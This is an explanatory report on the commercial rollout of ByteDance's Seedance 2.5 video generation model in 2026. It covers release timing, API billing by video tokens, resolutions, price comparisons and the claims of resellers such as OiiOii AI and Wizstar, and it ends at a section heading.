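# How Seedance 2.5 reached users through other companies' platforms in August 2026

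## What ByteDance released, and when others could sell it

Seedance 2.5 is a video generation model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind Douyin and TikTok. A user describes a scene in text, adds pictures, footage or sound to guide the model, and gets back a clip of up to 30 seconds with its own soundtrack. ByteDance launched the model in its own apps on 31 July 2026. On 7 August it opened the model's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model for a fee. By the end of that day in Beijing, companies issuing press releases from Los Angeles and New York were offering Seedance 2.5 in their own products. Much of the record of those weeks comes from announcements by companies with something to sell, and the dates are less clear-cut than those announcements suggest.

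### What the model does

The main change from Seedance 2.0, the previous version, is that Seedance 2.5 can generate 30 seconds of video at once instead of 15. *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio* (Kobsik, 2026) puts the limit of Google's Gemini Omni Flash at about 10 seconds. ByteDance Seed's launch post, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), includes an unbroken shot of a singer who talks to staff in her dressing room, walks down a backstage corridor, meets her dancers and steps out on stage, though ByteDance chose its own demonstrations. Seedance 2.5 also generates sound together with the picture, so the clip doesn't have to be dubbed afterwards.

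Users who want more than 30 seconds can submit the clip again and ask for a continuation. ByteDance has been inconsistent about how far a clip can be extended. In its launch post, it promised several rounds of extension and videos lasting minutes. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.5*, the product page, offers the "option to extend twice", which at 30 seconds a time would make a minute and a half. Dreamina (2026), ByteDance's creative website for users outside China, advertises a separate Long Video Mode of up to three minutes.

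A reference input is an image, video or audio clip that the user supplies with the prompt to guide the result. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 50 of these files at once (30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips), compared with 12 for Seedance 2.0. The user refers to the files by number. For example, Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and sells developers access to AI models, gives a sample prompt that combines the camera movement and pacing of the first video with the product from the first image. Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company that also lists the model, limits the combined length of the reference videos to 30 seconds, so ten videos could average at most three seconds each. Users can also supply audio as the only reference.

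In Dreamina, a creator edits a finished video by picking a moment, marking the part of the frame that is wrong and describing the correction. The rest of the clip is meant to stay the same. Vercel's interface uses the same kind of request for editing a video and for using it as a reference for a new one, and only the wording of the prompt determines which happens. For example, a prompt to follow a clip's camera movement produces a new video, while a prompt to replace a cat with a lion changes the existing one. Vercel warns that results are less predictable when one prompt asks for both.

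Praise for the model's quality comes mostly from ByteDance and the companies selling it. Hedra (2026), an AI video site, was franker than most, telling users on 7 August that Seedance 2.5 is slower and more expensive than 2.0. It also said that people in its own tests got better results on the first try on average, but gave no figures.

### Why every seller depends on ByteDance

ByteDance has not published the model's weights, the learned numbers that a computer needs to run it. Apiframe's *Seedance API*, a seller's notice on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, states, "No weights, fine-tuning, or local inference." A company that wants to offer Seedance 2.5 therefore cannot run it on its own machines and has to pass its customers' requests to ByteDance's servers, directly or through another seller.

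ByteDance sells that access through two platforms. Volcano Engine, its cloud business in mainland China, offers the model through Ark. BytePlus ModelArk sells the same models to businesses outside the mainland.

The companies that buy there include creative platforms, gateways and resellers, and one company can be more than one of these. A creative platform is a website that sells finished video tools to creators, usually for credits, and runs on other companies' models. A gateway gives developers one account, one bill and one interface for models from many companies. A reseller buys access to a model's API and sells it on at its own rate.

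To generate a video, the seller's software sends the model the prompt, the length, the resolution and links to any reference files. It then checks every few seconds whether the job has finished, and collects a link to the video. Companies that already sold Seedance 2.0 had little to build. APIYI, a reseller, told its customers in *Seedance 2.5 is live* (2026) that changing the model's name in the request "is the whole migration". This partly explains how so many sellers could be ready on the same day, although APIYI itself took three weeks longer.

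### From the June announcement to the August opening

ByteDance announced Seedance 2.5 more than six weeks before 7 August 2026 and launched it in its own apps the week before that date. Many sellers' announcements are dated 7 August and use the word "launch", which makes that day look like the model's debut.

ByteDance announced Seedance 2.5 on 23 June at Volcano Engine's FORCE conference. Schreiner (2026), in *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 breaks the 30-second barrier for AI video generation*, called it the centrepiece of five new models and gave early July as the launch date. Some business customers already had it in a closed test, according to itnews.pages.dev's *ByteDance Unveils Seedance 2.5 AI Video Model with 30-Second Native Generation*.

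Seedance 2.5 did not launch in early July. On 2 July the news portal 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *Seedance 2.5预计6日上线体验中心，一周后开放API* (2026) that a public trial would open on 6 July and the API a week after that. A week later, 凤凰网's *Seedance 2.5将于7月16开放API* (2026) gave 16 July as the API date, with earlier access for customers who had guaranteed spending of 90 million, presumably yuan. Both reports came from the same Chinese outlet, AI普瑞斯, and the second relied on an unnamed insider, so neither date was a public promise by ByteDance. Dreamina made a loose commitment in *Seedance 2.5 Release Date and Availability*, which told visitors to expect the model around mid-July. Atlas Cloud, a seller, lists 14 and 20 July as missed dates in *Seedance 2.5 Now Live* and counts a 22-day delay from 9 July to the launch.

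The reason for the model's delay is unclear. CometAPI's *Seedance 2.5 API pricing* lists BytePlus's identifier for the model as dreamina-seedance-2-5-260628. The last six digits appear to be a date. If they are, ByteDance had settled on this version by 28 June, and something other than training a newer version caused the delay.

On 31 July ByteDance put Seedance 2.5 into Jimeng, the Chinese counterpart of Dreamina, and into the paid version of its assistant Doubao. The API was "coming soon". The release date for users abroad is less clear. In a statement that day, Dreamina wrote that Seedance 2.5 would "start rolling out in the coming week" to subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America. It included the United States among the markets for a new image model, but not for Seedance 2.5. Three days later, in a press release, Dreamina described 31 July as a worldwide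 launch. The earlier statement is more specific and probably the better guide to what subscribers could use.

At least one outside company may have started before the API opened. On 30 July, *Seedance2.5*, from the Chinese news feed DoNews, reported that the American AI video company Pika and other overseas platforms would connect at the same time as ByteDance's own apps, a week before the general API. Pika's own listing, *Seedance 2.5*, gives no start date, so the 31 July date for Pika is based only on DoNews' report of the plan.

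The Seedance 2.5 API opened on the afternoon of 7 August. At 10:07 Beijing time, 凤凰网's *消息称Seedance 2.5将于今日下午两点开放API公测* (2026) relayed word that it would open at about 14:00 (06:00 UTC). At 14:14, *火山引擎上线Seedance 2.5 API服务* (2026), from the business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), reported that it had opened. Six minutes later, *字节 Seedance 2.5 视频模型 API 上线，原生支持 30 秒视频直出* (2026), from the technology site IT之家 (ITHome), named six Chinese platforms that already had the model.

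Yicai and ITHome both reported on Volcano Engine, the mainland business. The evidence for BytePlus is indirect. Sellers abroad had the model the same day, so BytePlus must have opened access at about the same time or given some of them access early.

### Who offered it, and from when

OiiOii AI (2026), an animation platform, issued its press release at 11:55 UTC on 7 August, about six hours after the expected opening. Wizstar (2026), which sells AI content tools to businesses, followed at 14:59. These are the times a newswire published the releases, and either company may have made the model available earlier. Wizstar had already announced on 5 August that it would be among the first to offer it.

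Several companies claimed to be first with Seedance 2.5. Bidnex's *First to Integrate Seedance 2.5!* (2026) made the claim on 7 August for two marketing and drama products, and Atlas Cloud made it in a headline. Dreamina, which claimed to be the first global platform, is the only one of these that had a week's lead, though Pika may have started on the same day as Dreamina.

There is less evidence of when other sellers started. AI Inspo (2026) gave its start date as 7 August, but in a press release dated 13 August. Segmind (2026), which sells developers access to many models, listed Seedance 2.5 in its notes for the week of 3 to 9 August. Vercel's model page, *Seedance 2.5*, gives the release date as 08/07/2026, which means 7 August, since the page also contains the date 06/23/2026 and so puts the month first. DomoAI (2026), an anime video platform, announced its launch on 19 August.

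| Date in 2026 | Seller | Kind of seller | What the date rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Dreamina | ByteDance's own site | ByteDance alone; access spread over the following week |
| 31 July | Pika | Creative platform and reseller | DoNews, reporting a plan the day before |
| 7 August, by 06:20 UTC | LibTV, TapNow and four other Chinese platforms | Creative platforms | IT之家 |
| 7 August, 11:55 UTC | OiiOii AI | Creative platform | Seller alone |
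| 7 August, 14:59 UTC | Wizstar | Creative platform | Seller alone |
| 7 August | Vercel | Gateway | Seller alone |
| 7 August | Hedra | Creative platform | Seller alone |
| 7 August | AI Inspo | Creative platform | Seller alone, six days afterwards |
| 3–9 August | Segmind | Gateway | Seller alone |
| 19 August | DomoAI | Creative platform | Seller alone |
| 28 August | APIYI | Reseller | Seller alone |
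| Not known | Cloudflare | Gateway | Its model page gives no listing date |

A date that comes only from the seller is still some evidence. The Chinese press independently established the opening date, and a company that already carried Seedance 2.0 could plausibly have switched to 2.5 within hours. AI Inspo's is the weakest of the 7 August dates because the company published it afterwards.

### Which resolutions customers could buy

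Sellers name a video's resolution by the height of the frame in pixels. A widescreen frame measures 854 by 480 pixels at 480p, 1280 by 720 at 720p and 1920 by 1080 at 1080p, the usual standard for high definition. A 4K frame is twice as wide and twice as tall as a 1080p frame, and it has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame.

When the API opened, customers could buy video at 480p and 720p. CometAPI lists these as BytePlus's published options, Hedra told its users that day that the model stopped at 720p, and Cloudflare offers the same two resolutions. The best available date for the arrival of 1080p is 18 August, when Segmind added it. APIYI offered 1080p from its first day, 28 August, and Pika sold it at a discount until 16 September in a promotion with BytePlus.

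Vercel's announcement of the model does not fit this timeline, because its sample code includes a resolution of 1920 by 1080. The announcement is undated, so Vercel may have written or revised it after 7 August. If not, some customers had 1080p from the start.

ByteDance's June promise of 4K seems to have concerned Seedance 2.0, though many people believed it was for Seedance 2.5. *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model* (2026) appeared on the day of the announcement, and Vercel still advertises "native 4K" on a page whose resolution settings end at 1080p. But Atlas Cloud, relying on press coverage of FORCE, writes that the 4K ByteDance presented there was for the Seedance 2.0 series. Apiframe's notice is consistent with this, listing Seedance 2.0 at up to 4K and 15 seconds. APIYI told customers in late August that Seedance 2.5 had no 4K. Customers who wanted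 4K that month had to use Seedance 2.0, which limited them to clips half as long.

On 24 October DoNews reported that Volcano Engine had released a 4K version of Seedance 2.5 and that some film and television companies were trying it, making quick drafts at 480p and the final version in 4K. Picsart's *Seedance 2.5*, an undated sales page from a photo and video editing company, offers the same routine of cheap drafts and a final render in up to 4K. So the 4K version reached at least one outside platform, probably after the October trial began.

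## What ByteDance charges for a clip

ByteDance charges API customers by the frame size and length of the video they generate. BytePlus's list price for customers outside mainland China is about $0.23 a second for a widescreen clip at 720p, or $1.16 for five seconds and $6.93 for the full 30 seconds. At 480p, the smallest frame size, the list price is about $0.10 a second, well above the $0.06 a second that OiiOii AI advertises. People who use Dreamina or Jimeng directly pay in credits.

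### How ByteDance counts video tokens

ByteDance bills in video tokens. Volcano Engine and BytePlus use the same formula, according to Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared*. For a request with no video among its reference inputs, the formula is:

tokens = width × height × frames per second × seconds ÷ 1,024

The width and height are those of the finished video, in pixels. One token therefore pays for 1,024 pixels of a single frame, the area of a square measuring 32 pixels on each side. Seedance 2.5 produces 24 frames a second, so a second of widescreen video at 720p comes to:

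1,280 × 720 × 24 ÷ 1,024 = 21,600 tokens

A five-second clip uses 108,000 tokens, and a 30-second clip uses 648,000. CometAPI gives BytePlus's rate as $10.70 per million tokens, and Vercel charges its customers the same rate.

| Resolution (widescreen, no video input) | Tokens per second | Cost per second | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480p | 9,607.5 | $0.10 | $0.51 | $3.08 |
| 720p | 21,600 | $0.23 | $1.16 | $6.93 |
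| 1080p (rate inferred) | 48,600 | $0.57 | $2.84 | $17.06 |

CometAPI also relays BytePlus's published example prices of $0.514 for a five-second clip at 480p and $1.156 for one at 720p. The formula gives both prices to the tenth of a cent, which is good evidence that CometAPI copied the rate correctly.

BytePlus's 1080p rate is less certain, because CometAPI's account of the price list only covers resolutions up to 720p. Segmind's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing* lists $12.32 per million tokens at 1080p. Segmind charges about 5% more than BytePlus at the two lower resolutions, and if it adds the same margin at 1080p, BytePlus's rate is $11.70. Pika's 1080p price, before a temporary discount, implies almost the same rate. A 1080p clip would then cost about two and a half times as much as the same clip at 720p, mostly because the frame has 2.25 times as many pixels.

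Actual bills are slightly higher than the formula implies. APIYI (2026) published charges from its billing logs, including $1.3721 for five seconds at 720p at its own rate of $12.60 per million tokens. That is about 108,900 tokens, 900 more than the formula gives, and one frame at 720p is exactly 900 tokens. Segmind describes the same count, "24 frames a second plus one". The extra frame costs about a cent at the list price. When a job finishes, ByteDance's reply includes the number of tokens used, which determines the charge.

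BytePlus charges only for videos the model successfully generates, but customers pay full price for clips they reject. In CometAPI's example, 70 of 100 five-second clips at 720p pass review, which raises the cost of each usable clip from $1.16 to about $1.65.

### Why adding a video rarely saves money

If a request contains a video, the rate falls from $10.70 to $6.40 per million tokens. But ByteDance then counts the seconds of both input and output video, using the output's frame size for both. A low-resolution reference clip therefore costs as much as a high-resolution one of the same length. The formula does not count still images or sound.

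BytePlus's most expensive published example is $4.84 for a five-second clip at 720p, more than four times the price of the same clip without a reference video. The example assumes 30 seconds of input, so ByteDance bills for 35 seconds:

35 × 21,600 × $6.40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $4.84

A minimum charge applies when the reference video is very short. According to Volcano Engine's price page, a five-second clip costs the same with two seconds of input as with four, although the formula would give seven billable seconds in the first case and nine in the second. The page mentions a minimum but doesn't give its length. Lee (2026), in *Seedance 2.5 has a minimum billing window*, calculated it after getting a cost estimate wrong for reAPI, a service that sells the model. Lee divided the lowest published price by the token rate and by the number of tokens in a second of video, and got nine seconds at both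 480p and 720p.

According to Segmind, ByteDance bills the input as at least two-thirds of the output's length, rounded up to a whole second. The minimum billed input is four seconds for a five-second clip and 20 seconds for a 30-second clip. Lee had arrived at an equivalent rule but warned that ByteDance's worked examples cover only five-second outputs. Segmind's page makes the rule more credible at other lengths, since Segmind sells the model and has reason to know how ByteDance bills for it.

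| Input video | Output at 720p | Seconds billed | Cost | Same output without video input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 9 | $1.24 | $1.16 |
| 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 | $1.38 | $1.16 |
| 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 35 | $4.84 | $1.16 |
| 2 seconds | 30 seconds | 50 | $6.91 | $6.93 |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 | $8.29 | $6.93 |

The minimum almost exactly offsets the lower rate. In China, where the discount for video input is 40%, a customer pays three-fifths of the normal rate on at least five-thirds as many seconds, so the bill is no less than it would be without video input. Abroad the discount is very slightly larger, so the 30-second clip is two cents cheaper with a two-second reference. ByteDance may have chosen the minimum to stop customers from attaching a two-second clip to a request for 30 seconds of video and cutting the bill from $6.93 to $4.42.

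The same billing applies to editing and extending a video, which APIYI lists among the requests with video input. A customer who submits a 30-second clip at 720p to correct one object, and gets 30 seconds back, pays $8.29, compared with $6.93 for generating a new clip from text. ByteDance gives no discount for changing only a small part of the frame, though editing can still be the better buy if the rest of the clip is worth keeping.

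Lee writes that the exact price of an edit can't be known in advance, because the request has to let the model set the length of the result. Lee's service reserves enough money for 30 seconds of output and refunds the unused part when the video arrives.

### The rise from Seedance 2.0

Volcano Engine charges mainland customers 70 yuan per million tokens without video input and 42 yuan with it. At the higher rate, a second of 720p video costs about 1.51 yuan, and a five-second clip costs 7.56 yuan. *How Much Is Seedance 2.5?* (2026), a price guide from Leadde, a company that sells software for business videos, listed both rates on 2 August, so sellers had at least five days to work out their own prices before the API opened.

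For Seedance 2.0 at 720p, the rates were 46 yuan for requests without video and 28 yuan for requests with it. On the day the API opened, 凤凰网 reported increases of 24 and 14 yuan, or 52% and 50%. The maximum price of a single clip rose more because Seedance 2.5 makes longer clips. A 30-second clip at 720p cost 45.36 yuan, about three times as much as a 15-second clip, the longest that Seedance 2.0 could generate at once.

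The 46-yuan rate dates from March, when CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported it. Volcano Engine's example at the time was a 15-second video that used about 308,880 tokens. At the 46-yuan rate, that video cost 0.95 yuan a second, which TechNode (2026) rounded to one yuan.

On the day it opened the Seedance 2.5 API, Volcano Engine discounted two lighter versions of the old model, Seedance 2.0 fast and Seedance 2.0 mini, until 7 September. 凤凰网 reported that the price of mini at 720p fell as low as about 0.2 yuan a second. Seedance 2.5 cost more than seven times as much per second.

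BytePlus charges about 4% more abroad than Volcano Engine charges in China, at April's exchange rate. CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) used a rate of 6.817 yuan to the dollar that month, which makes 70 yuan $10.27 and 42 yuan $6.16. The gap would disappear at about 6.54 yuan to the dollar. The yuan strengthened in the spring, as CnTechPost's March conversion implies a rate of about 6.91. If that continued, the gap in August was smaller than 4%. Either way, a seller abroad would save little by finding a way to buy from the mainland platform.

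The increase abroad is harder to measure. BytePlus opened the Seedance 2.0 API to customers outside China in April, but the best evidence of its dollar price is indirect. Atlas Cloud lists Seedance 2.0 at $0.1512 a second at 720p on OpenRouter, an American gateway. At 21,600 tokens a second, that is exactly $7.00 per million tokens. If OpenRouter was passing on BytePlus's rate without a markup, the price abroad rose by 53%, almost the same as in China.

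Atlas Cloud probably mislabels OpenRouter's $7.00 figure as a price with video input. At April's exchange rate, the Chinese price was about $4.11 per million tokens with video input and about $6.75 without it, which is much closer to $7.00. APIYI puts Volcano Engine's token rate for Seedance 2.5 at about 1.5 times the rate for 2.0, which supports the Chinese half of the comparison but not the dollar half.

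Some similar models were cheaper than Seedance 2.5. In late August, CometAPI charged $0.231 a second for 720p video from Seedance 2.5, compared with $0.10 for Wan 3.0 and $0.1232 for Vidu Q3, two other Chinese models. Leadde lists the standard version of Google's Veo 3.1 at $0.40 a second with sound and the fast version at $0.10. Per-second prices don't account for how many attempts a usable clip takes, and a customer who needs an unbroken 30-second shot may not be able to get it from a cheaper model.

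### Cheaper and larger versions in the autumn

Volcano Engine's price for Seedance 2.5 at 720p appears to have stayed the same until at least mid-November. On 12 November the company introduced a cheaper version, Seedance 2.5 flash, at about 0.99 yuan a second for 720p video made from text or images. 凤凰网's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.5 flash* (2026) reports that this is about 34% less than Seedance 2.5, which implies a price of 1.50 yuan a second for the full model, close to the 1.51 yuan calculated from the August rate.

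The price of flash also matches the old price of Seedance 2.0. At 21,600 tokens per second of video, 0.99 yuan a second is about 46 yuan per million tokens. Volcano Engine says that flash is better overall than Seedance 2.0 and generates video twice as fast as the full Seedance 2.5. If that is right, mainland customers who had accepted the August price increase, or had kept using Seedance 2.0 to avoid it, could now get most of the improvement at the old price.

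Flash can still generate 30 seconds at once, but it accepts only 10 images, 5 videos and 5 audio clips, and its maximum resolution is 720p. 杨 (2026), in *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 flash 视频模型*, described flash as the choice for frequent, high-volume work and the full model as the choice for 1080p and 4K. Volcano Engine planned to open the flash API on Ark on 15 November. The launch reports give flash's price only in yuan and do not mention BytePlus.

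The 4K version became generally available through Volcano Engine's API on 16 November, but 凤凰网's *火山引擎宣布Seedance 2.5 4K API全面开放* (2026) gives no price. 4K video takes 194,400 tokens a second, nine times as many as 720p. At the 720p price per token, that would cost about $2.08 a second, or $62 for a 30-second clip, but ByteDance may well have set a different rate for 4K. The only published comment on the price comes from a film studio in the October trial, which told a business news site that the price was lower than expected (钛媒体, *火山引擎启动Seedance 2.5 4K 企业试用*).

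By the standard formula, a studio could make about 20 drafts of a shot at 480p with the tokens needed for one 4K render.

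## OiiOii AI: an animation service founded by a former ByteDance manager

OiiOii AI is an animation platform. A user types in an idea, and the software writes a script, designs the characters and uses a video model to produce the shots. The company announced Seedance 2.5 about six hours after the API opened. It promised no queue and advertised prices on its site starting at $0.06 a second, which is 42% below ByteDance's list price for even the smallest frame size.

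### The company and its founder

In its release of 7 August, OiiOii AI says that its founder, identified only as Naonao, started the company in July 2025 and officially launched the service in April 2026. The company is expanding in the United States, Japan and Taiwan. The American launch came later, and OiiOii AI (2026) announced it on 28 July, telling customers that Seedance 2.5 was "arriving soon".

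*OiiOii*, a profile by the investment data company Preqin, gives a different founding date. It lists OiiOii as the trading name of Pole Interactive Technology, founded in 2024 in Xiamen, China. According to Preqin, the company makes animated short dramas, sells software subscriptions and custom animation, and closed an early funding round in March 2026 with Xinglian Capital and Primavera Capital Group. Both founding dates could be right if the company existed before it started work on OiiOii. OiiOii's press releases carry San Francisco and Los Angeles datelines and don't mention Xiamen.

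Naonao led the effects business for CapCut and Douyin/TikTok at ByteDance, and before that ran the animation business at Bilibili, a Chinese video site. According to the July announcement, she also held a product job on WeChat at Tencent. Her work on CapCut, which Dreamina belongs to, gives her a personal link to ByteDance but isn't evidence that OiiOii gets special terms. OiiOii doesn't claim a partnership with ByteDance or a discount in either release, and it wasn't unusually early to get the model, since six Chinese platforms had it within 20 minutes of the expected opening.

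OiiOii's relationship with HOGI.AI is unclear. The July and August releases list one press contact at the agency Big Picture PR and another, Sherry Liu, at HOGI.AI. A 5 August release, in which OiiOii AI (2026) announced a tool for making music videos, also lists contacts at both. None of the three explains what HOGI.AI is or mentions it when describing OiiOii. It could be a marketing firm that OiiOii hired or a related company.

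### What the seven agents do

OiiOii divides the work among seven agents, programs that each use AI models to do one part of a production. Together they handle the script, the characters and scenes, the storyboard, the music and the final video.

According to Dataconomy's *OiiOii AI makes animation feel like directing, not prompt engineering* (2026), the user supplies a sentence or a short description, and OiiOii's agents turn it into a script. The agents then design the characters and scenes, break the story into shots on a storyboard and write a prompt for each scene. The article is unsigned and reads like an advertisement, but it is more specific than OiiOii's releases about which models the service uses. In June, Google's Gemini could expand the script and work out the prompts, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 drew the characters and laid out the scenes, and Seedance 2.0 animated them, with Sora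 2 and Kling 3.0 as alternatives. Seedance 2.5 is therefore an upgrade to one component of OiiOii's service.

The new features that OiiOii advertised on 7 August are ByteDance's. One, which OiiOii calls "3D white-model previs", lets a creator plan the staging and camera path with untextured 3D figures before making the final video. ByteDance Seed lists the same kind of input as a "clay render" reference. The 30-second clips, 50 reference inputs, local editing and synchronised sound also come with the model, so any seller with full access to the API could offer them.

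OiiOii's own contribution is supposed to be consistency. A character's face can change from one generated clip to the next, which ruins a story told over many shots. OiiOii says it keeps faces the same with a "face-ID system" and stores characters, scenes and styles in libraries for reuse. It hasn't explained how this works with Seedance 2.5. The simplest method would be to attach the same character pictures to every request, and the new model's limit of 30 images is more than enough for that. Longer clips also help because they leave fewer joins where a face can change. A three-minute film needs at least six clips of 30 seconds, compared with 12 of 15 seconds.

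An OiiOii customer therefore pays mainly for a workflow. Naonao argues in the release that a good 30-second shot takes more prompt-writing skill than most creators want to learn. Some customers may still use the site mostly to reach the model. SJinn, a competing service, says on its page *OiiOii* that OiiOii also offers plain image and video generation. Gaga.art, another competitor, described two modes when OiiOii was still in an invitation-only test: one produces everything at a click, and the other lets the user direct the work through dialogue.

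Whether the workflow saves money depends on how many bad clips it prevents. If OiiOii's prompts raised the success rate from the 70% in CometAPI's example to 90%, a usable five-second clip would cost $1.28 instead of $1.65. Dataconomy claims that the service reduces retries, but neither Dataconomy nor OiiOii gives a success rate.

### Could OiiOii really offer Seedance 2.5 without a queue?

A seller of Seedance 2.5 can't add capacity by buying more computers, because the model runs only on ByteDance's servers. Suppliers of AI models commonly limit how many requests a customer may send per minute and how many jobs it may run at once. When a seller's users together exceed these limits, the seller has to make some of them wait.

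The wait can grow quickly because video is slow to generate. Apiframe gives about 300 seconds as the typical time for a Seedance 2.5 request. If a seller is allowed to run 100 jobs at once, it can finish about 100 every five minutes. If 2,000 users each submitted a job at the same moment, the last ones would wait about 95 minutes for their jobs to start. With a quota of 2,000, every job would start immediately and take about five minutes.

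OiiOii promised every user immediate access, whereas some platforms charge for a better place in the queue. Sousaku AI's *Pick Your Plan* offers four levels of queue priority, from "standard" on the free plan to "ultra-fast" on the most expensive. The free plan allows two jobs at once, and the most expensive allows eight.

The promise of no queuing appealed to people who remembered the release of Seedance 2.0. 钛媒体 (TMTPost), a Chinese business news site, recalled in August that users were queuing for more than 10 hours a day a week after that model came out. Companies also had trouble getting access. CnTechPost reported that in early March, ByteDance still restricted Seedance 2.0 to internal use and a first group of invited business customers. OiiOii had already advertised Seedance 2.0 "without queuing" in its July announcement, and it made the same promise for Seedance 2.5 in the August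 release.

There is little evidence for the claim beyond OiiOii's own word. Dataconomy says OiiOii "works directly with model providers", so its users spend less time in public queues. Buying directly would avoid any queue at an intermediary, but OiiOii would still depend on the quota ByteDance gave it. The article also predates Seedance 2.5 and mentions only shorter waits. OiiOii's test phase is weak evidence too. By OiiOii's own account, more than 100,000 people signed up for 100 places, and a service that coped with 100 testers may still struggle with many more users.

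OiiOii published the claim within hours of the API opening, when it had almost no experience of demand for the new model. The claim may well have been true that afternoon, but it is weak evidence of what customers experienced in the following weeks, because OiiOii has published no waiting times or quota and there appears to be no independent test.

"Full capacity" may instead refer to the model's features. Chinese companies often advertise the complete version of an AI model as 满血 ("at full health"), a term from video games. If OiiOii was translating that phrase, it was promising the complete model, with 30-second clips and all 50 references. That would be easier to deliver than unlimited simultaneous jobs, and a user could check it with a single request.

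Two days before Seedance 2.5 was released, OiiOii said that its music-video tool could produce a first cut in about three minutes. If Apiframe's figure is typical, a first cut made with Seedance 2.5 would take longer, even if OiiOii generated all the clips at once.

### What the $0.06 price could mean

OiiOii says "Generation across OiiOii starts at $0.06 per second," without naming a model or a resolution. The sentence appears in a paragraph about Seedance 2.5 credits, so a reader could easily take it as the price of Seedance 2.5.

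| What the price covers | Dollars per second |
|---|---|
| OiiOii's advertised minimum | 0.06 |
| Seedance 2.5 at 480p, Volcano Engine | about 0.10 |
| Seedance 2.5 at 480p, BytePlus | 0.103 |
| Seedance 2.5 at 480p with video input, BytePlus's cheapest example | 0.111 |
| Seedance 2.5 at 720p, BytePlus | 0.231 |

Buying in mainland China wouldn't explain the difference, because Leadde lists Volcano Engine's price for five seconds at 480p as 3.36 yuan, or just under $0.10 a second at April's exchange rate. The lower token rate for requests with video input wouldn't explain it either, since the cheapest example that CometAPI relays from BytePlus still costs $0.553 for five seconds.

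The $0.06 price is most likely for a different model. OiiOii advertises more than 30 models, and "across OiiOii" suggests a minimum for the whole site. Several models could fit, though the evidence doesn't prove which one OiiOii meant. Coinis, another seller, charges $0.06 a second for Seedance 1.5 Pro at 720p. Seedance 2.0 would cost about $0.065 a second at 480p if Volcano Engine charged the same token rate as at 720p. The discounted Seedance 2.0 mini cost mainland customers only about $0.03 a second in August, which would have left a seller room for profit at $0.06.

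OiiOii may instead have factored its launch offer into the $0.06 price. The offer doubled a customer's first purchase of credits reserved for Seedance 2.5 at no extra charge. If the ordinary price was $0.12 a second, the free credits would bring it down to $0.06. That ordinary price is plausible, since it is about 17% above BytePlus's list price at 480p. But the release's subheading advertises double credits "plus" generation from $0.06, which suggests that they are separate offers. Credits that work only for Seedance 2.5 also wouldn't lower a price that applies across the site.

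If the doubled credits did account for the price, OiiOii was probably selling at a loss to attract customers. At the list price, a 30-second clip at 480p would cost OiiOii $3.08 and bring in $1.80, before spending on scripts, pictures or payment fees. A recently funded company could afford that loss on first purchases, and some customers would never use all their credits, but keeping the price that low permanently would be much harder.

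ByteDance's own introductory offer is far more generous. Dreamina's *Seedance Price* advertises a first month for $0.29 to eligible American customers. The month includes 1,575 credits, enough for about 43 seconds of Seedance 2.5 video at 720p, which would cost nearly $10 through the API. Dreamina calculates that the offer works out to about $0.0068 a second, but warns that customers can't buy video by the second at that rate.

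OiiOii may have received a volume discount, but it would need 42% off the list price to break even at 480p and 74% off at 720p. BytePlus ran a promotion with Pika, so a platform's customers don't always pay the list price. But there is no report of a discount for OiiOii, and the spending guarantee reported in July was for earlier access. That guarantee would also have been a large commitment for a company that had only just raised an early funding round.

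Other prices also make $0.06 look too low for regular use of Seedance 2.5. Gaga.art put the price of OiiOii's test version at about $10 for a minute of animation, or $0.17 a second, though that may have included the script and artwork. *Seedance 2.5 Pricing*, a comparison by Higgsfield, a creative platform that sells the model, found that an eight-second clip at 1080p cost between $6.27 and $13.06 on five platforms, including Dreamina and its own. BytePlus probably charges about $4.55 for that clip, so all five charged at least a third more. With the same markups, Seedance 2.5 at 480p would cost between $0.14 and $0.30 a second.

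The release does not give the number of credits a second of Seedance 2.5 uses at each resolution, or the price of credits after the first purchase. A creator would need both to plan a project on OiiOii.

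## Wizstar and AI Inspo: Seedance 2.5 sold beside rival models

Wizstar and AI Inspo let customers choose among video models from several companies. Both sell Seedance 2.5 alongside H3, a model from MiniMax, another Chinese AI company. At launch, Wizstar gave all users unlimited free access to H3 but required $0.99 or a paid membership for Seedance 2.5. AI Inspo offered new users an unspecified number of free credits to try Seedance 2.5.

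### Who runs the two platforms

Wizstar mainly sells AI avatars, digital presenters that read out a customer's script. On 21 July, Wizstar (2026) named Samsung, Midea, FAW-Volkswagen and the Chinese carmaker Leapmotor among its customers. It claimed that an avatar of Leapmotor's chief operating officer had increased lead conversion by 44% and cut the cost of winning a customer by 64%, but gave no baseline or period for either figure. It also sells avatars that host live shopping broadcasts 24 hours a day, according to its *Beyond Content Creation* (2026).

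Two weeks after adding Seedance 2.5, Wizstar launched on Product Hunt, a site where users vote on new products. Its pitch was entirely about avatars and didn't mention Seedance. Wizstar finished first that day with 323 votes, according to hunted.space, which tracks Product Hunt launches.

It is unclear who owns Wizstar. Its press releases carry a New York dateline but don't name an owner or a director. The employee who introduced the company in Product Hunt's *Wizstar* gave only the name Starry. Software Advice's *Wizstar*, a software directory entry, lists the vendor only as "Wizstar" and gives the product's languages as Chinese and English.

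Wizstar Private Limited was registered in Singapore on 8 April 2026, according to Scam.SG (2026), a site for checking businesses, which lists its activities as software development and the production of advertisements and corporate videos. Those activities are consistent with the Wizstar website, but there is no direct evidence that this company runs it. If it does, it was less than four months old when it named Samsung as a customer, so the avatar business probably began under another company or name. Starry's remark that the team had spent a few years working with online retailers and brands also suggests this.

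Even less is known about AI Inspo, which describes itself as a browser-based workspace for making video, images and music (AI Inspo, 2026). It issued its announcement from Hong Kong and didn't name an owner, an employee or a customer.

### What the press releases can prove

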